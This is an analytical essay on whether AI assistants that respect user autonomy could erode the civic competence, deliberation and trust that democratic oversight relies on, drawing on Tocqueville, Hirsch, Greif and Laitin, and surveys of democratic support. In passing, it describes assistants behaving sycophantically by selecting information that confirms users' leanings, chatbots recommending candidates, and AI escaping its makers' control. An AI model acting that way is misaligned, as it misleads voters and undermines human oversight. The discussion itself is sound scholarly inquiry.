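# Can AI that respects its users' autonomy erode the civic capacities that liberal oversight depends on?

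## The question and its terms

Liberal democracies control powerful actors partly through their citizens, who vote, argue, complain and mostly obey rulings they dislike. AI assistants now help people with much of this. The question is whether assistants that do just what each user wants could, over the years, leave citizens collectively less able to govern themselves, and so less able to govern AI. The worry belongs with older arguments in political theory about self-undermining orders, which are political or economic systems whose normal working weakens the conditions they need to last.

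Suppose a citizen, Ruth, has a job, two children and little spare time. Each morning her AI assistant gives her a five-minute news summary and answers her questions about it. Before the local election she lists what she cares about (buses, council tax, the library), the assistant compares the candidates' records with her list, and she picks a candidate. When the council stops collecting garden waste on her street, the assistant drafts a complaint that cites the right rule, and she changes a line and sends it. These are all cases of delegation, in which she hands an AI a task or judgement that she would otherwise have done or made herself. The question is what could still go wrong if every answer she gets is accurate and every choice stays hers.

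Ruth is invented, but her case closely resembles real ones. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours one September evening going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT instead of with a friend or relative. ChatGPT would not tell him how to vote, but offered to check the candidates against criteria he chose. Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*, reports a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints to Newport City Council in Wales.

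Real assistants fall short of Ruth's. Just before the US midterms, McQue (2026) described chatbots that got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Such failures matter, but better engineering might remove them, and hardly anyone defends them. This report assumes them away to examine the harder case, whether an assistant that respects its users' autonomy can still erode their civic capacities.

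Ruth has more facts about the news than before, but the assistant chose which report to believe, which figure mattered and what to read next. If people keep such skills by using them, hers may fade while the answers she gets stay good. She would find out only when she had to judge something without help, or judge the company that makes the assistant. When she learns that the council cut a bus route, she may also never think to ask which committee cut it or who could bring it back. *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (2026) argues more generally that AI systems "provide answers but not civic orientation", meaning a sense of the roles, responsibilities and purposes that make public action intelligible.

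Consulting a chatbot about his ballot affects people other than Johnson. If he had discussed the races with a neighbour, the neighbour would have heard the views of a man who usually votes Republican but considers himself on the left on immigrants and refugees. A chatbot can give Johnson the arguments the neighbour would have made, but it doesn't expose the neighbour to Johnson's views.

One well-drafted complaint letter helps Ruth and probably helps the council, but ten thousand could overwhelm it. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 surges in demand for public services, across 11 jurisdictions, that officials or reputable secondary sources attributed to the public's use of AI. For example, some German social courts, which hear welfare disputes, largely blamed AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. The collection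 cannot show that AI caused the surges, because it includes only cases that someone had already blamed on AI, and only some of the surges it charts begin around ChatGPT's release in 2022. It is still plausible that AI contributed, because governments built many legal and regulatory routes on the assumption that few of the people who could use them would, as Freedman (2026) points out in *Drowning in slop*.

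A rule is collectively self-defeating when everyone follows it successfully but ends up worse off by their own aims. "Delegate your civic chores" could become such a rule. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 adults live in Ruth's town and delegation saves each of them three hours a year. Suppose also that each person who delegates reduces the town's shared knowledge, argument and goodwill by the equivalent of five hours, spread evenly over everyone. Ruth's share of the loss she causes is less than two seconds, so she is right to delegate, and so is each of her neighbours. But if all 10,000 delegate, each gains three hours and loses five. Respecting every individual choice does nothing to prevent this. If each person's delegation caused a loss of two hours instead of five, the town would come out ahead, so the argument depends on measurements as well as a mechanism.

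### How many people use AI assistants

Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports OpenAI's latest figure of 1.2 billion people a week, up from the 900 million that CTV News reported in late February. The latest figure may be too high because, as OpenAI acknowledges in its own study, a person with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once. In Britain, 63% of the population had used ChatGPT or a competitor by May 2026, according to Freedman. In the US, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that about half of adults used chatbots and about a quarter did so daily. Their report, *Americans and AI 2026*, is based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February.

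Civic uses are much rarer. In the Pew survey, 13% of adults got news from chatbots. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that weekly use for news had risen from 7% to 10% globally in a year. It was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, but only 1% of people called AI their main source. Schmitz and colleagues cite a classification in which about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini concern dealings with government. So if delegation is going to change whole electorates, either most of the change is still to come, or it will come from habits that people pick up at work and carry into politics.

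### The terms

An autonomy-respecting AI is designed to serve its user's aims and leave decisions to the user, without coercion or manipulation. People disagree about how much this requires. On the choice-preserving reading, an AI respects autonomy if every option stays open and the user can always refuse its advice. Ruth's assistant easily meets this standard. On the capacity-protecting reading, it must also leave intact her ability to judge for herself, and nobody can tell whether it does without knowing how years of use affect her. In *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, Cavalli describes autonomy as an ongoing process that depends on a person's surroundings, not as a fixed trait. This is a reason to take the stricter reading seriously.

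The word "otherwise" in the definition of delegation limits it to things people would have done themselves without AI. Several voters told NPR that they turn to chatbots for down-ballot races, the lesser offices that the press barely covers. A voter who would have guessed or left that line blank has not delegated anything under this definition, and may have learned something from the chatbot.

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI to agree with, flatter or side with its user more than the facts warrant. An assistant can be sycophantic even if everything it says is true, by choosing which truths to mention. Rafael Batista, a postdoctoral fellow at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select information that reinforces a user's existing leaning, so that people come away "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

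Liberal oversight is the control of powerful actors through elections, legislatures, courts, regulators, a free press and voluntary associations. "Liberal" is used here as in political philosophy, for a politics of individual rights and limits on power, not as in American party politics. Cavalli observes that societies build liberal institutions as if people were independent and self-governing, even where that is not quite true. Civic capacities are the abilities and dispositions that citizens need to govern together, and the argument about AI concerns competence, deliberation and trust.

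Civic competence is the knowledge, skill and persistence needed to judge public questions and the people in office. Suppose a town votes on a measure to restrict data centres, which house the computers that run AI. A voter has to weigh conflicting figures for electricity bills and water use, ask who produced them, and decide whether the councillors who dealt with the developer deserve another term.

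Deliberation is the exchange of reasons among people who disagree and must decide together. At a public hearing on whether the local schools should buy an AI tutor, a parent, a teacher and the supplier's engineer each know something the others do not, and the school board has to answer them with everyone listening.

Social trust is the expectation that most other people, including strangers, will deal fairly. It differs from confidence in the government, though the two may well move together. If a regulator orders AI companies to withdraw a feature, a company that expects its rivals to comply loses little by complying too, but one that expects them to cheat has a reason to cheat first, and no regulator has enough staff to enforce the order against a whole industry.

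In the policy paper *AI and Democratic Citizenship*, Giovanola (2026) similarly describes democracy as depending on citizens who can assess information, meet disagreement without hostility, take part as equals and hold institutions to account. Giovanola also warns that dependence on AI may reduce the "stock of shared civic competences" on which democratic societies rely.

### The argument in five premises

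1. Liberal oversight needs a certain level of civic capacities.
2. People keep these capacities up mainly by using them.
3. AI that serves individual users displaces or distorts that use.
4. Nothing else makes good the loss.
5. The loss reaches the institutions that would have to correct AI.

If all five premises hold, AI that respects each user's choices weakens a society's ability to notice the damage and repair it. The last premise distinguishes this harm from others caused by new technologies. Societies often respond to those harms by legislating, more or less competently, but this one would reduce their ability to legislate competently.

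The argument depends on all five of its premises. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33% (0.8^5). This figure slightly understates the concern, because the premises can be partly true and a partial loss of capacity could still matter. It also overstates the concern in one respect, because capacities could decline as the argument predicts and still stay above the level that oversight needs. The premises imply a decline, but we need evidence to know how large it would be.

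The evidence for the first premise comes from comparing places to see whether those where citizens know less, argue less or trust each other less also control their officials and companies less well, and whether the decline in capacities came first. Almost everyone accepts that oversight needs some civic capacity, but people disagree about how much. Democracies have long functioned even though most citizens, as Giovanola describes them, citing the philosopher Thomas Christiano, make political decisions with limited time, energy and resources.

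To test the second premise, researchers need to follow the same people for years, or find cases where practice starts or stops for reasons unrelated to a person's interest in politics, such as a change in the rules for jury service. Otherwise the facts fit equally well with the rival explanation that school and family make people capable, and capable people then take part more.

The third premise is the best suited to experiments, because researchers can give some people an assistant and others none, then take it away and test both groups. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that citizens who outsource the forming of opinions to AI may lose some of their capacity for independent reasoning, and that AI could produce agreement without the civic learning that makes agreement valuable. Surveys of actual use are more encouraging. The Reuters Institute found that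 42% of people who use chatbots for news ask follow-up questions and 33% ask how reliable a source is. The heaviest news consumers are also the most likely to use chatbots for news, at 18%, against 7% of people who get news once a day. This use looks at least as much like practice in independent reasoning as a substitute for it. Three in ten US adults told Pew that chatbots help keep them informed, and only 5% said that chatbots hurt, but people are bad at noticing the loss of a skill they have not recently needed.

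Because the fourth premise is a negative claim, one good counterexample would weaken it. Schools, citizens' assemblies or better-designed assistants might make up for the loss, and so might easier access itself. Schmitz and colleagues cite a study in which reports rose by 33% when Boston introduced an app for requesting city services. People whom paperwork used to keep out may gain more civic practice than others lose. Based on precedent, Schmitz and colleagues also expect that governments can stop most flooding, although the quickest remedies, such as fees, often make access less equal. Deciding the matter would take evidence on whether such gains reach the people who are losing capacities and whether they are large enough to offset the loss.

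Supporting the fifth premise requires showing that citizens' loss of civic capacity affects institutions, by examining votes on AI measures, public hearing records, how regulators use their staff's time and how often companies comply. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a parallel in automated government, where opaque decisions create distrust and disable the democratic capacities people would need to rebuild trust. Those systems make decisions about citizens rather than working for them, so the parallel shows only that such a loop is conceivable. Opinion polls are also hard to interpret. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of US adults have little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. This could be a symptom of failing trust, but it could also be the considered view of the attentive citizens that oversight needs.

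### How the worry differs from its neighbours

Every system in Ruth's case does what its user wants, so there is nothing to expose, ban or switch off. A law against manipulation would prohibit none of it, and an auditor who went through her assistant's answers would find them accurate. Several better-known fears about AI and democracy sound similar, but in those somebody or something works against the citizen's will, and the remedy starts with exposing it, banning it or switching it off. A campaign, a company or a foreign government may use AI to manipulate people deliberately. A state may use it to censor or watch its citizens. AI may also escape its makers' control and act against everyone's wishes.

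In practice, the dangers can reinforce each other. Giovanola treats disinformation, "hypersuasion" (intensive AI persuasion tailored to each person's weak points) and the offloading of mental work as distinct risks, but argues that hypersuasion works best on people who have already begun to delegate their thinking. It is also not always easy to tell whether an AI respects its users' autonomy. A company that tunes its assistant to keep people coming back can claim, sometimes correctly, that it is giving them what they want.

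The distinction still matters for interpreting the evidence. A study in which a chatbot built to persuade changed people's votes is evidence about manipulation. Whether the five premises are true depends on what happens to people whose assistants work as intended.

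## Arguments that a political order can wear away its own supports

The idea that success can ruin a society is very old. In *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (1982), the economist Albert Hirschman retells a version in which the Roman republic won its victories through sobriety, civic pride and bravery, but the victories brought luxury, which destroyed first those virtues and then the republic. Hirschman notes that this explanation of Rome's fall was discredited long ago. Later writers have still told similar stories about democracy, capitalism and the liberal state. They disagree about what wears away, and even more about whether anyone can restore it.

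### Habits that people lose through disuse

The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville toured the United States in the early 1830s. In *Democracy in America*, he describes individualism, then a new term, as a "mature and calm feeling" that leads citizens to withdraw into a circle of family and friends and leave the rest of society to itself. He traces it to equality. In an aristocracy, almost everyone has a patron or dependants, so people are tied to each other whether they like it or not. Equality produces many people who are neither rich nor powerful but have enough money and education to look after themselves. They owe nothing to others and expect nothing from them, so they easily come to believe that they can manage alone.

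Tocqueville argued that equality makes associations both necessary and hard to form. A rich nobleman can found a hospital by himself, but equal citizens have to form an association to do it, and it needs a lot of members. Many of his countrymen thought the government should do whatever individuals no longer could. He replied that the more the government takes the place of associations, the more people lose the idea of combining, and the more they need the government. People lose the skill of working together because they stop using it, and a central government can't restore it by doing still more for them.

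Near the end of *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville imagines that a democratic people might come to live under an "immense and tutelary power" that looks after their security, provides their pleasures and manages their main concerns. It is mild and seldom forces anyone to act, but it leaves people less and less to decide. They may still elect their government, which Tocqueville thought far better than having an unaccountable ruler, but he doubted that elections gave them enough practice in making decisions. Such people stop depending on the government "just long enough to select their master" and then go back to being looked after. In time, he thought, they would become unable to choose their rulers well, even though that choice was the only power they had left.

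Tocqueville cared a great deal about small local matters. Few people follow national affairs closely, but a man who hears that a road may cross the end of his land sees at once that public business affects him. If local people have to settle the question themselves, they meet repeatedly, learn to get along, and eventually choose to do what they first did out of necessity. Tocqueville believed that Americans had already overcome individualism in this way, so he was describing a danger that a democracy can avoid. His evidence was mostly what he had seen in America, France and England, which differ in too many ways to show how much local self-government achieved on its own.

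### Morals that markets inherit

In the twentieth century, several economists and sociologists made similar arguments about capitalism. Fred Hirsch, a British economist, titled part of his book *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) "The Depleting Moral Legacy". Markets need people who mostly tell the truth, keep their promises and restrain themselves. Hirsch thought that capitalist societies had inherited these virtues from earlier societies, and largely from religion, and that the virtues weakened as people got used to pursuing their own advantage and lived more among strangers. In a passage that Hirschman quotes, Hirsch writes that "habits and instincts based on communal attitudes and objectives have lost out".

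Hirsch also explained why markets cannot replace what they use up. Suppose a bank supervisor could earn much more in a few years by going easy now on the banks that might hire her. The economy depends on her honesty. But a system that runs on self-interest gives her no reason to care about the general interest, so if she does care, she must have learned to elsewhere.

Hirschman suggests that this argument appealed to people in the 1970s because economists had by then studied situations such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each pursue their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Real markets had not broken down like this, so it was easy to conclude that people were unknowingly following older norms, and that these norms were now running out. That conclusion doesn't follow, because people might just as well have learned to cooperate by trading with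 each other.

Daniel Bell, an American sociologist, thought that capitalism was using up the work ethic. In *The Cultural Contradictions of Capitalism* (1976), he pointed out that companies want employees who work hard, save and wait for their rewards, but want customers who enjoy themselves now. The employees and customers are largely the same people. Bell put much of the blame on instalment credit, which let families buy things before they had earned the money. Companies could hardly teach thrift, because their profits depended on the spending.

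Hirschman calls arguments of this kind the *dolce vita* scenario, and objects that they overstate the importance of personal saving. An economy can keep growing while households save little, if companies reinvest their profits and invent things. This is a good reply to the claim that pleasure-seeking will stop growth, but it does less to answer Bell's other worry, that people who put private pleasures first will not accept sacrifices for public purposes.

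In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter had already argued that capitalism would not survive, because "its very success undermines the social institutions which protect it". Some of this protection came from the aristocracy. Schumpeter thought that business people were good at making money but bad at ruling, and had long relied on nobles to run the state and the army. Capitalism destroyed the nobles' power. It then weakened its own defenders, as big companies replaced owners, who would have fought for their factories, with salaried managers and scattered shareholders, who probably wouldn't. It also taught people to question authority. In another passage that Hirschman quotes, Schumpeter describes how people who began by questioning "the credentials of kings and popes" went on to attack private property. Business people could not win back the public's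 loyalty, because hardly anyone feels as loyal to a stock exchange as people once felt to a king.

Hirschman objects that capitalist societies also have ways of preserving themselves, such as factory laws, social security and government action against slumps. So far he looks right, because more than eighty years after Schumpeter's prediction, socialism has not replaced capitalism in the rich countries Schumpeter had in mind. But the prediction is very hard to test, because Schumpeter counted a century as a short time in such matters, and a defender could still say that it is too early to judge.

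### What a liberal state may not force

Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a German constitutional lawyer and later a constitutional court judge, asked in 1964 what sustains a state that no longer rests on a shared religion. His best-known sentence is that "the liberal, secularized state is sustained by conditions it cannot itself guarantee" (translation as quoted in Tinnevelt 2025, *Militant Constitutionalism and the Paradoxes of Liberalism*). The main condition is that citizens restrain themselves and want the state to last. A government can make people pay taxes and appear in court, but it can't make them care about the constitution, and it would stop being liberal if it used force to try. Böckenförde called this reliance on its citizens a "great gamble" for the sake of liberty.

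Böckenförde's sentence describes a gamble that could pay off, and it mentions no process that uses the conditions up, so it is not a prediction of decline. He also thought the state had some power to help, and Tinnevelt stresses that a state that cannot guarantee the right attitudes can still support and protect them. As Künkler and Stein explain in *Statism, Secularism, Liberalism*, Böckenförde thought that civic morality had to come from individuals and civil society, and that civil society needed the rights and liberties that the state secures.

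In *Why Liberalism Failed* (2018), the American political theorist Patrick Deneen argues that liberalism failed because it succeeded. On his account, earlier thinkers understood freedom as self-command, which people learned in families, churches and local communities, but liberals redefined freedom as being able to do as one likes. People who accept this definition loosen their ties to the groups that used to teach self-command. The state and the market then take over what those groups did, which makes it even easier to live without those groups. Deneen thinks liberals cannot restore the ties because they see any authority strong enough to teach self-command as a restriction on choice.

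This spiral is close to Tocqueville's, and Deneen draws on him. But Tocqueville counted local self-government and associations among the free institutions themselves, whereas Deneen treats them as an older inheritance that liberalism is using up. Some of the disagreement about whether a liberal order can renew its supports is therefore about which institutions count as part of that order.

### The case that commerce civilises people

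Many eighteenth-century writers watched trade expand and came to the opposite conclusion from Hirsch. Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that commerce "polishes and softens" barbaric ways, and Hirschman calls this view the *doux-commerce*, or gentle-commerce, thesis. He found the clearest explanation of how commerce might have this effect in a handbook for merchants by Samuel Ricard, first published in 1704. A merchant needs a good reputation to get credit, so he learns to be honest, prudent and reserved, or at least to appear so.

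The complaint that money dissolves older ties is about as old as the opposing view. Hirschman finds it among the English opponents of Robert Walpole's government in the 1730s. It gained ground after the Industrial Revolution, when Europe experienced the kind of upheaval its trade had caused on other continents. Supporters of the two views almost never answered each other.

Both could be right about different markets. In the economists' ideal market, huge numbers of anonymous buyers and sellers have all the information they need, so they don't have to get to know each other. But Hirschman points out that in most real markets people bargain, complain and come back to the same supplier, and such dealings can create ties. A restaurant owner may lose years of business by cheating a regular, but probably loses nothing by cheating a tourist. Even rivalry can bring people closer. The German sociologist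 Georg Simmel, whom Hirschman quotes, thought that competition could teach a seller to guess a customer's innermost wishes, which usually only love can do.

Hirschman also describes two rival views of feudalism's legacy. Some critics blamed capitalism's troubles on feudal remnants it had failed to clear away, such as middle-class deference to aristocrats. The political scientist Louis Hartz argued instead that the United States suffered from having no feudal past, because it never developed the variety of political ideas that Europeans gained from struggles over their own. Anyone who says that a society is using up its inheritance therefore has to say which parts of that inheritance were helping.

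Hirschman himself concludes that markets probably strengthen and weaken their moral basis at the same time, much as a company has both income and expenses. A crisis is possible if the losses exceed the gains for long enough, but anyone who predicts one should say what special circumstances would cause it. The question is then how fast each process runs, which evidence could in principle answer, rather than what the nature of capitalism is.

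### How Genoa's peace undermined itself

Most of these arguments don't explain why people would stop keeping up an arrangement that suits everyone, or why they wouldn't notice. Greif and Laitin's *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (2004) offers a general answer. In game theory, an institution is self-enforcing when each person does best by following its rules as long as the others do too. Such an institution can still weaken without an outside shock, because people's behaviour slowly changes background conditions, such as how rich they are, whom they feel loyal to and what they know how to do. Greif and Laitin call these conditions quasi-parameters. People can treat them as fixed from one year to the next, but not over fifty years.

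An institution is self-reinforcing if the slow changes it causes make its rules worth following in a wider range of circumstances, and self-undermining if they narrow that range. In either case, people may behave as before for a long time, because they don't see or understand the changes or because they expect everyone else to keep to the old rules. Since behavior lags behind the changes, a break looks sudden when it comes.

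Greif and Laitin's example of a self-undermining institution is medieval Genoa. From 1096, consuls from the leading clans governed the city. Each of the two main clans was strong enough to try to seize it, but held back because the other could fight. Peace allowed them to trade, and trade made Genoa richer and so more worth seizing. Each clan feared that the other would take advantage of any moment of weakness, so both fortified their quarters, built up networks of supporters and taught their members to avenge insults to the clan.

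A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the peace could look safe for so long. Suppose that control of the city is worth *V*, and that in peacetime the two clans share it equally. A clan that attacks by surprise has a 60% chance of winning everything, but loses *C* by fighting. Keeping the peace is at least as good as attacking when *V*/2 ≥ 0.6*V* − *C*, that is, when *V* is at most ten times *C*. If *C* is 10, the clans keep the peace when the city is worth 60 and still keep it when trade has raised its value to 90, so their behaviour doesn't reveal that the margin has shrunk. If the value then rises to 110, each clan has a reason to attack.

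In Genoa, an outside threat hid the problem. From 1154, the emperor Frederick Barbarossa tried to regain control of northern Italy, and a civil war would have left the city open to him. In the simplified version, this threat raises the cost of fighting from 10 to, say, 20, so peace holds until the city is worth 200. The clans cooperated, won possessions overseas and made the city worth perhaps 150. Then, in 1164, civil wars in Germany drew the emperor away. The cost of fighting fell back to 10, which had been enough to keep the peace before 1154, but Genoa was now too valuable for that, and a long civil war began.

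In 1194 the Genoese, under pressure from a later emperor, hired a *podestà*, an outsider who governed the city for a year with his own soldiers and judges and received a high wage if his term went well. The clans could rely on him to oppose any of them that tried to take over, since a clan that controlled the city would have no reason to pay him. This restored peace for a while, but gave nobody a reason to disarm. Noble families merged into larger groups with a shared surname, commoners gained enough wealth and organisation to form their own faction, and eventually the podestà could not maintain the balance of power either.

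Venice started out much like Genoa, with clans fighting over the office of doge, the city's ruler. In 1032 the Venetians began to limit the doge's powers, and they later came to choose him through a long series of lotteries and committees that no clan could control. They also shared the profits of government among all the important clans, regardless of their strength, so clans had little to gain from arming. Clan loyalties slowly faded. Greif and Laitin therefore count Venice's institutions as self-reinforcing.

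A political order can become more stable while becoming less free. Puga and Trefler, in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, describe how, from 1297, a small group of very rich merchants blocked competition in Venice. An order can also become more stable while working less well. Greif and Laitin point out that a successful pension system helps people live longer and gives them less reason to have children, which makes pensions harder to pay for but also raises the share of voters who want them.

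Two cities are too few to show how common self-undermining institutions are, and Greif and Laitin already knew the outcome when they chose which conditions to emphasise. Their account still sets a useful standard for the older arguments. Anyone who claims that an order is wearing away its supports should name the background condition and explain how ordinary behaviour changes it. Tocqueville comes closest to meeting this standard. His condition is people's skill at working together, which he thinks they lose by letting the government act for them.

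### Three claims that people run together

The arguments that predict decline have a common form:

1. The order lasts only while some support stays above a minimum level.
2. People who live normally under the order use the support up faster than anyone renews it.
3. The order cannot make up the difference by means that fit its own principles.

If these premises stay true for long enough, the order fails through its own normal working. The argument gains very little from the point, which people often add, that the order did not produce the support itself. A fishing village does not produce fish, but it can live off the sea for a thousand years. It is in trouble only if the villagers catch fish faster than the fish breed, and can neither restock the sea nor fish less.

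There are three separate claims here: that a political order does not produce its supports, that it consumes them, and that it cannot restore them. An order that consumes its supports and cannot restore them will decline, while one that only fails to produce them depends on whoever does. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguishes these claims in an interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (2025). He worries that liberalism does not create the conditions for its own survival, but denies that it undermines norms of cooperation, charity and mutual support. Liberalism is still vulnerable on this view, because other forces might undermine those norms and liberals might then not know how to respond.

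Böckenförde's sentence is also about vulnerability. Tocqueville thought that equality wears away the habit of association, but that free institutions can restore it. Hirsch, Schumpeter and Deneen hold that the order they describe wears away its supports and has no adequate way of its own to restore them, so their claim needs the most evidence.

A real decline does not have to end in failure. Suppose a society starts with 100 units of some support and uses up 4% of what is left each year, while families, schools and congregations add 2 units a year. It loses 2 units overall in the first year, then less each year as the stock shrinks, until it levels off at 50. A political order that needs 60 units will fail after about forty years, while one that needs 40 can go on indefinitely, though with less to spare in a crisis. Someone who measured only the first twenty years would see the same fall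 in both cases.

### Whether a liberal order can renew its supports

John Rawls, the American philosopher, thought that a just society produces the loyalty it needs. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he described how people might acquire a sense of justice in three stages. Children come to love and trust parents who plainly love them. Later, as members of schools, teams and workplaces, they come to trust people who do their fair share, and feel guilty when they don't do their own. Finally, as citizens, they see that just institutions have benefited them and those they care about, and come to value upholding those institutions for its own sake. At each stage people respond in kind to how others treat them, so just institutions reinforce themselves. Unjust institutions may not, and Rawls's account gives little reason to expect such loyalty in a society whose citizens have good reason to think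 that the rules favour somebody else.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls accepted that people who think freely will go on disagreeing about religion and philosophy, and that his earlier argument had relied on them sharing more of a moral outlook than they would. In effect, free institutions would wear away the agreement that was meant to keep them stable. He proposed that these institutions could rest instead on an overlapping consensus, in which Catholics, Muslims, atheists and others support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. If he was right, a political order can survive the loss of one support as long as another does the same job.

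The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas answered Böckenförde in 2004. He argued that citizens create solidarity when they argue about what their constitution requires, so democracy does not have to draw it from religion or nationality. Two groups may fight for years over the limits of free speech without agreeing, but if they keep taking the dispute to courts, newspapers and elections, they have a history of treating each other as fellow citizens. Tinnevelt builds on Habermas's theory and adds that citizens must be attached to the constitution itself, including its limits on what a majority may do.

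Habermas conceded that solidarity could dry up if markets took over too much of life and citizens became isolated individuals who used their rights mainly against each other. He blamed this on changes in the wider society rather than on democracy itself, but it would still harm democracy. His reply works only where people take part. It therefore answers the claim that a liberal order cannot produce its own supports, but it does not show that any particular society produces enough of them.

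The law professor Andrew Koppelman disputes the claim that liberalism wears away its own supports. In *The Post-Liberalism Debate* (Koppelman, Williams and Pilkington, 2026), he complains that Deneen and other postliberals, who want to replace liberalism, call its decay inevitable without saying what causes it. Plato explained how citizens who compete for honour could turn into citizens who compete for money, and Marx explained in detail how capitalism would run into crises. Koppelman finds nothing comparable in Deneen. He mainly disputes Deneen's later claim, in *Regime Change* (2023), that a tyrannical liberalism is "not a contradiction of liberalism but its fulfilment". Koppelman cites evidence that the intolerance postliberals complain of became widespread only around 2015, and asks why it took so long if liberalism caused it. He adds that this intolerance has led liberals to found new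 organisations to defend free speech.

Jacob Williams, a political theorist, replies in the same collection that the mechanism can be explained. He argues that prosecutions of people who prayed outside abortion clinics or quoted the Bible on sexuality all follow from one ideology, which existing liberal regimes promote. This would account for the resemblance between the cases, but it would not show whether liberal toleration produced the ideology or merely failed to keep it out.

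The long delay is a weaker objection than it seems, because a slow loss of self-restraint could go unnoticed for generations, just as Genoa's peace lasted for decades while its margin shrank. But anyone who explains the delay this way has to show what was changing in the meantime. Deneen can at least point to families, churches and local communities, whose strength researchers can try to measure. The claim that toleration turns into tyranny by its own logic is much harder to check.

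Showing that an order cannot restore its supports is harder still, because somebody may always find a new way to do it. In Genoa, the podestà stopped the clans from fighting but left them their reasons to arm, whereas Venice's rules changed what a clan could gain by being strong. The contrast suggests that a remedy that controls only behaviour can hide a loss of support without stopping it. Under Böckenförde's limit, a liberal state may not coerce people into loyalty, but it may still fund schools and hand decisions to towns. Philosophers disagree about how far it may go in shaping its citizens' characters.

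The practical difficulty may be that lost supports take time to grow back. Greif and Laitin cite a study of France by the political scientist Jonah Levy, who found that as the state took more control of the economy, it sidestepped local business associations and eventually undermined them. When a left-wing government in the 1980s wanted small and medium-sized firms to lead an economic revival from below, it could not find local business groups to work with. Such groups could in principle have grown back, but the government needed them straight away.

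## What earlier democracies and earlier media show

If free societies erode what they depend on, some of the loss should be visible by now, because several democracies are more than a century old and most people in rich countries grew up with television. Political scientists have asked whether people value democracy less as they get more of it, and economists have compared towns that got television or fast internet early with towns that got them later. None of this research concerns AI assistants, but it bears on two of the five premises: that people maintain their civic capacities by using them, and that something they freely choose can displace that use.

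### Support for democracy

*In the Mood for Democracy?* (Claassen 2023) corrects and repeats a 2020 analysis in which democracy seemed to lower support for itself. The idea comes from research on public spending, where opinion often works like a thermostat, with people starting to want less spending when a government spends more. Claassen used well over a thousand national surveys, covering more than a hundred countries and nearly three decades, to estimate public support for democracy in each country each year. When a country became more democratic by one standard deviation (roughly, a typical country's distance from the average), support fell by 0.061 standard deviations at once, and by 0.088 in all before it began to recover. People reacted against stronger courts, legislatures and individual rights, which limit what a majority's government can do, but not against freer elections.

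Even if Claassen is right, democracy does not undermine itself. In Claassen's account, support for democracy rises when a government attacks it, and support that falls after an increase in democracy slowly returns to its old level.

The finding has also held up badly. Claassen's model estimates support for each country and year with a margin of error, but the analysis used only the best estimates. If a country's estimate drops from 0.50 to 0.45 and either figure could easily be wrong by 0.10, support there may not have fallen at all. Tai, Hu and Solt (2024), in *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty*, reran the same models with values drawn from the whole range of plausible ones, and the effect was no longer statistically significant, which means that chance could easily have produced it. They still did not find it after adding about a third more survey data, or when they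 later corrected their data and allowed for several ways of interpreting "don't know" answers. A more comforting finding of Claassen's, that public support helps democracies to survive, also disappeared under the same check.

Failing to find an effect does not show that there is none. *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support* (Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence. It uses surveys of about 560,000 people in 110 countries to test whether people who have lived under democracy for longer support it more, counting each person's years under democracy since age six. Suppose one country became a democracy in 1980 and its neighbour in 1990. In 2000, a 40-year-old in the first country has had 10 more years of democracy than a 40-year-old in the second. For 20-year-olds the gap is only 4 years, because the count starts at six. If experience of democracy builds support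 for it, support should differ more between the two countries' 40-year-olds than between their 20-year-olds.

On average, ten more years under democracy raised support for democracy by about 4% of a standard deviation. This effect is small, since even twenty more years would close less than half of the gap in support between people who finished high school and people who did not. Nearly all of the effect came from years in which democracy was successful. Acemoglu and colleagues counted a year as economically successful unless growth was unusually poor, so roughly three years in four qualified. Years of democracy with poor growth had no detectable effect. They found much the same pattern when they defined success by low corruption, peace or public services.

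Other social changes that accompanied democracy could have produced the same pattern, and no statistical control can rule that out completely. But democratic years before a person's birth made no difference to their support, and experience of democracy did not predict opinions on non-political matters such as family and neighbours, so a general change in attitudes is a less likely explanation. The result fits Rawls's expectation that institutions win the loyalty of people they treat well, and it counts against any claim that democratic life in itself erodes that loyalty.

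It is much less informative about civic capacities, because someone can tell a survey that democracy is the best system without knowing what the local council does. Tai and colleagues point out that the usual questions do not ask what people would do if democracy got in the way of their party or a policy they wanted, and Hu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *An Incomplete Recipe*, argue that a single scale ignores the several dimensions of democratic support. Support and competence could even move in opposite directions. If AI helped councils answer complaints within a day, people might think better of democracy while understanding less of how it works, like the contented citizens Tocqueville imagined.

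### Entertainment television in Italy

Italian law banned private television until 1976, and then allowed it only at local level. The businessman Silvio Berlusconi got round this by having local stations in different places show the same programmes at the same time. By 1984 he owned three such networks, which later became Mediaset. In 1985 about half of all Italians could receive them well. After the government lifted the restrictions, Berlusconi expanded coverage to 98% by the end of 1990.

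Light entertainment filled 63% of Mediaset's airtime and films another 27%, whereas RAI, the public broadcaster, devoted 34% to news and 22% to educational programmes. Mediaset had no news programmes until 1991, and Berlusconi founded his party only in December 1993. So for most of a decade, millions of Italians freely chose entertainment with almost no political content. The case is useful for the argument about AI, which also starts from people getting what they want.

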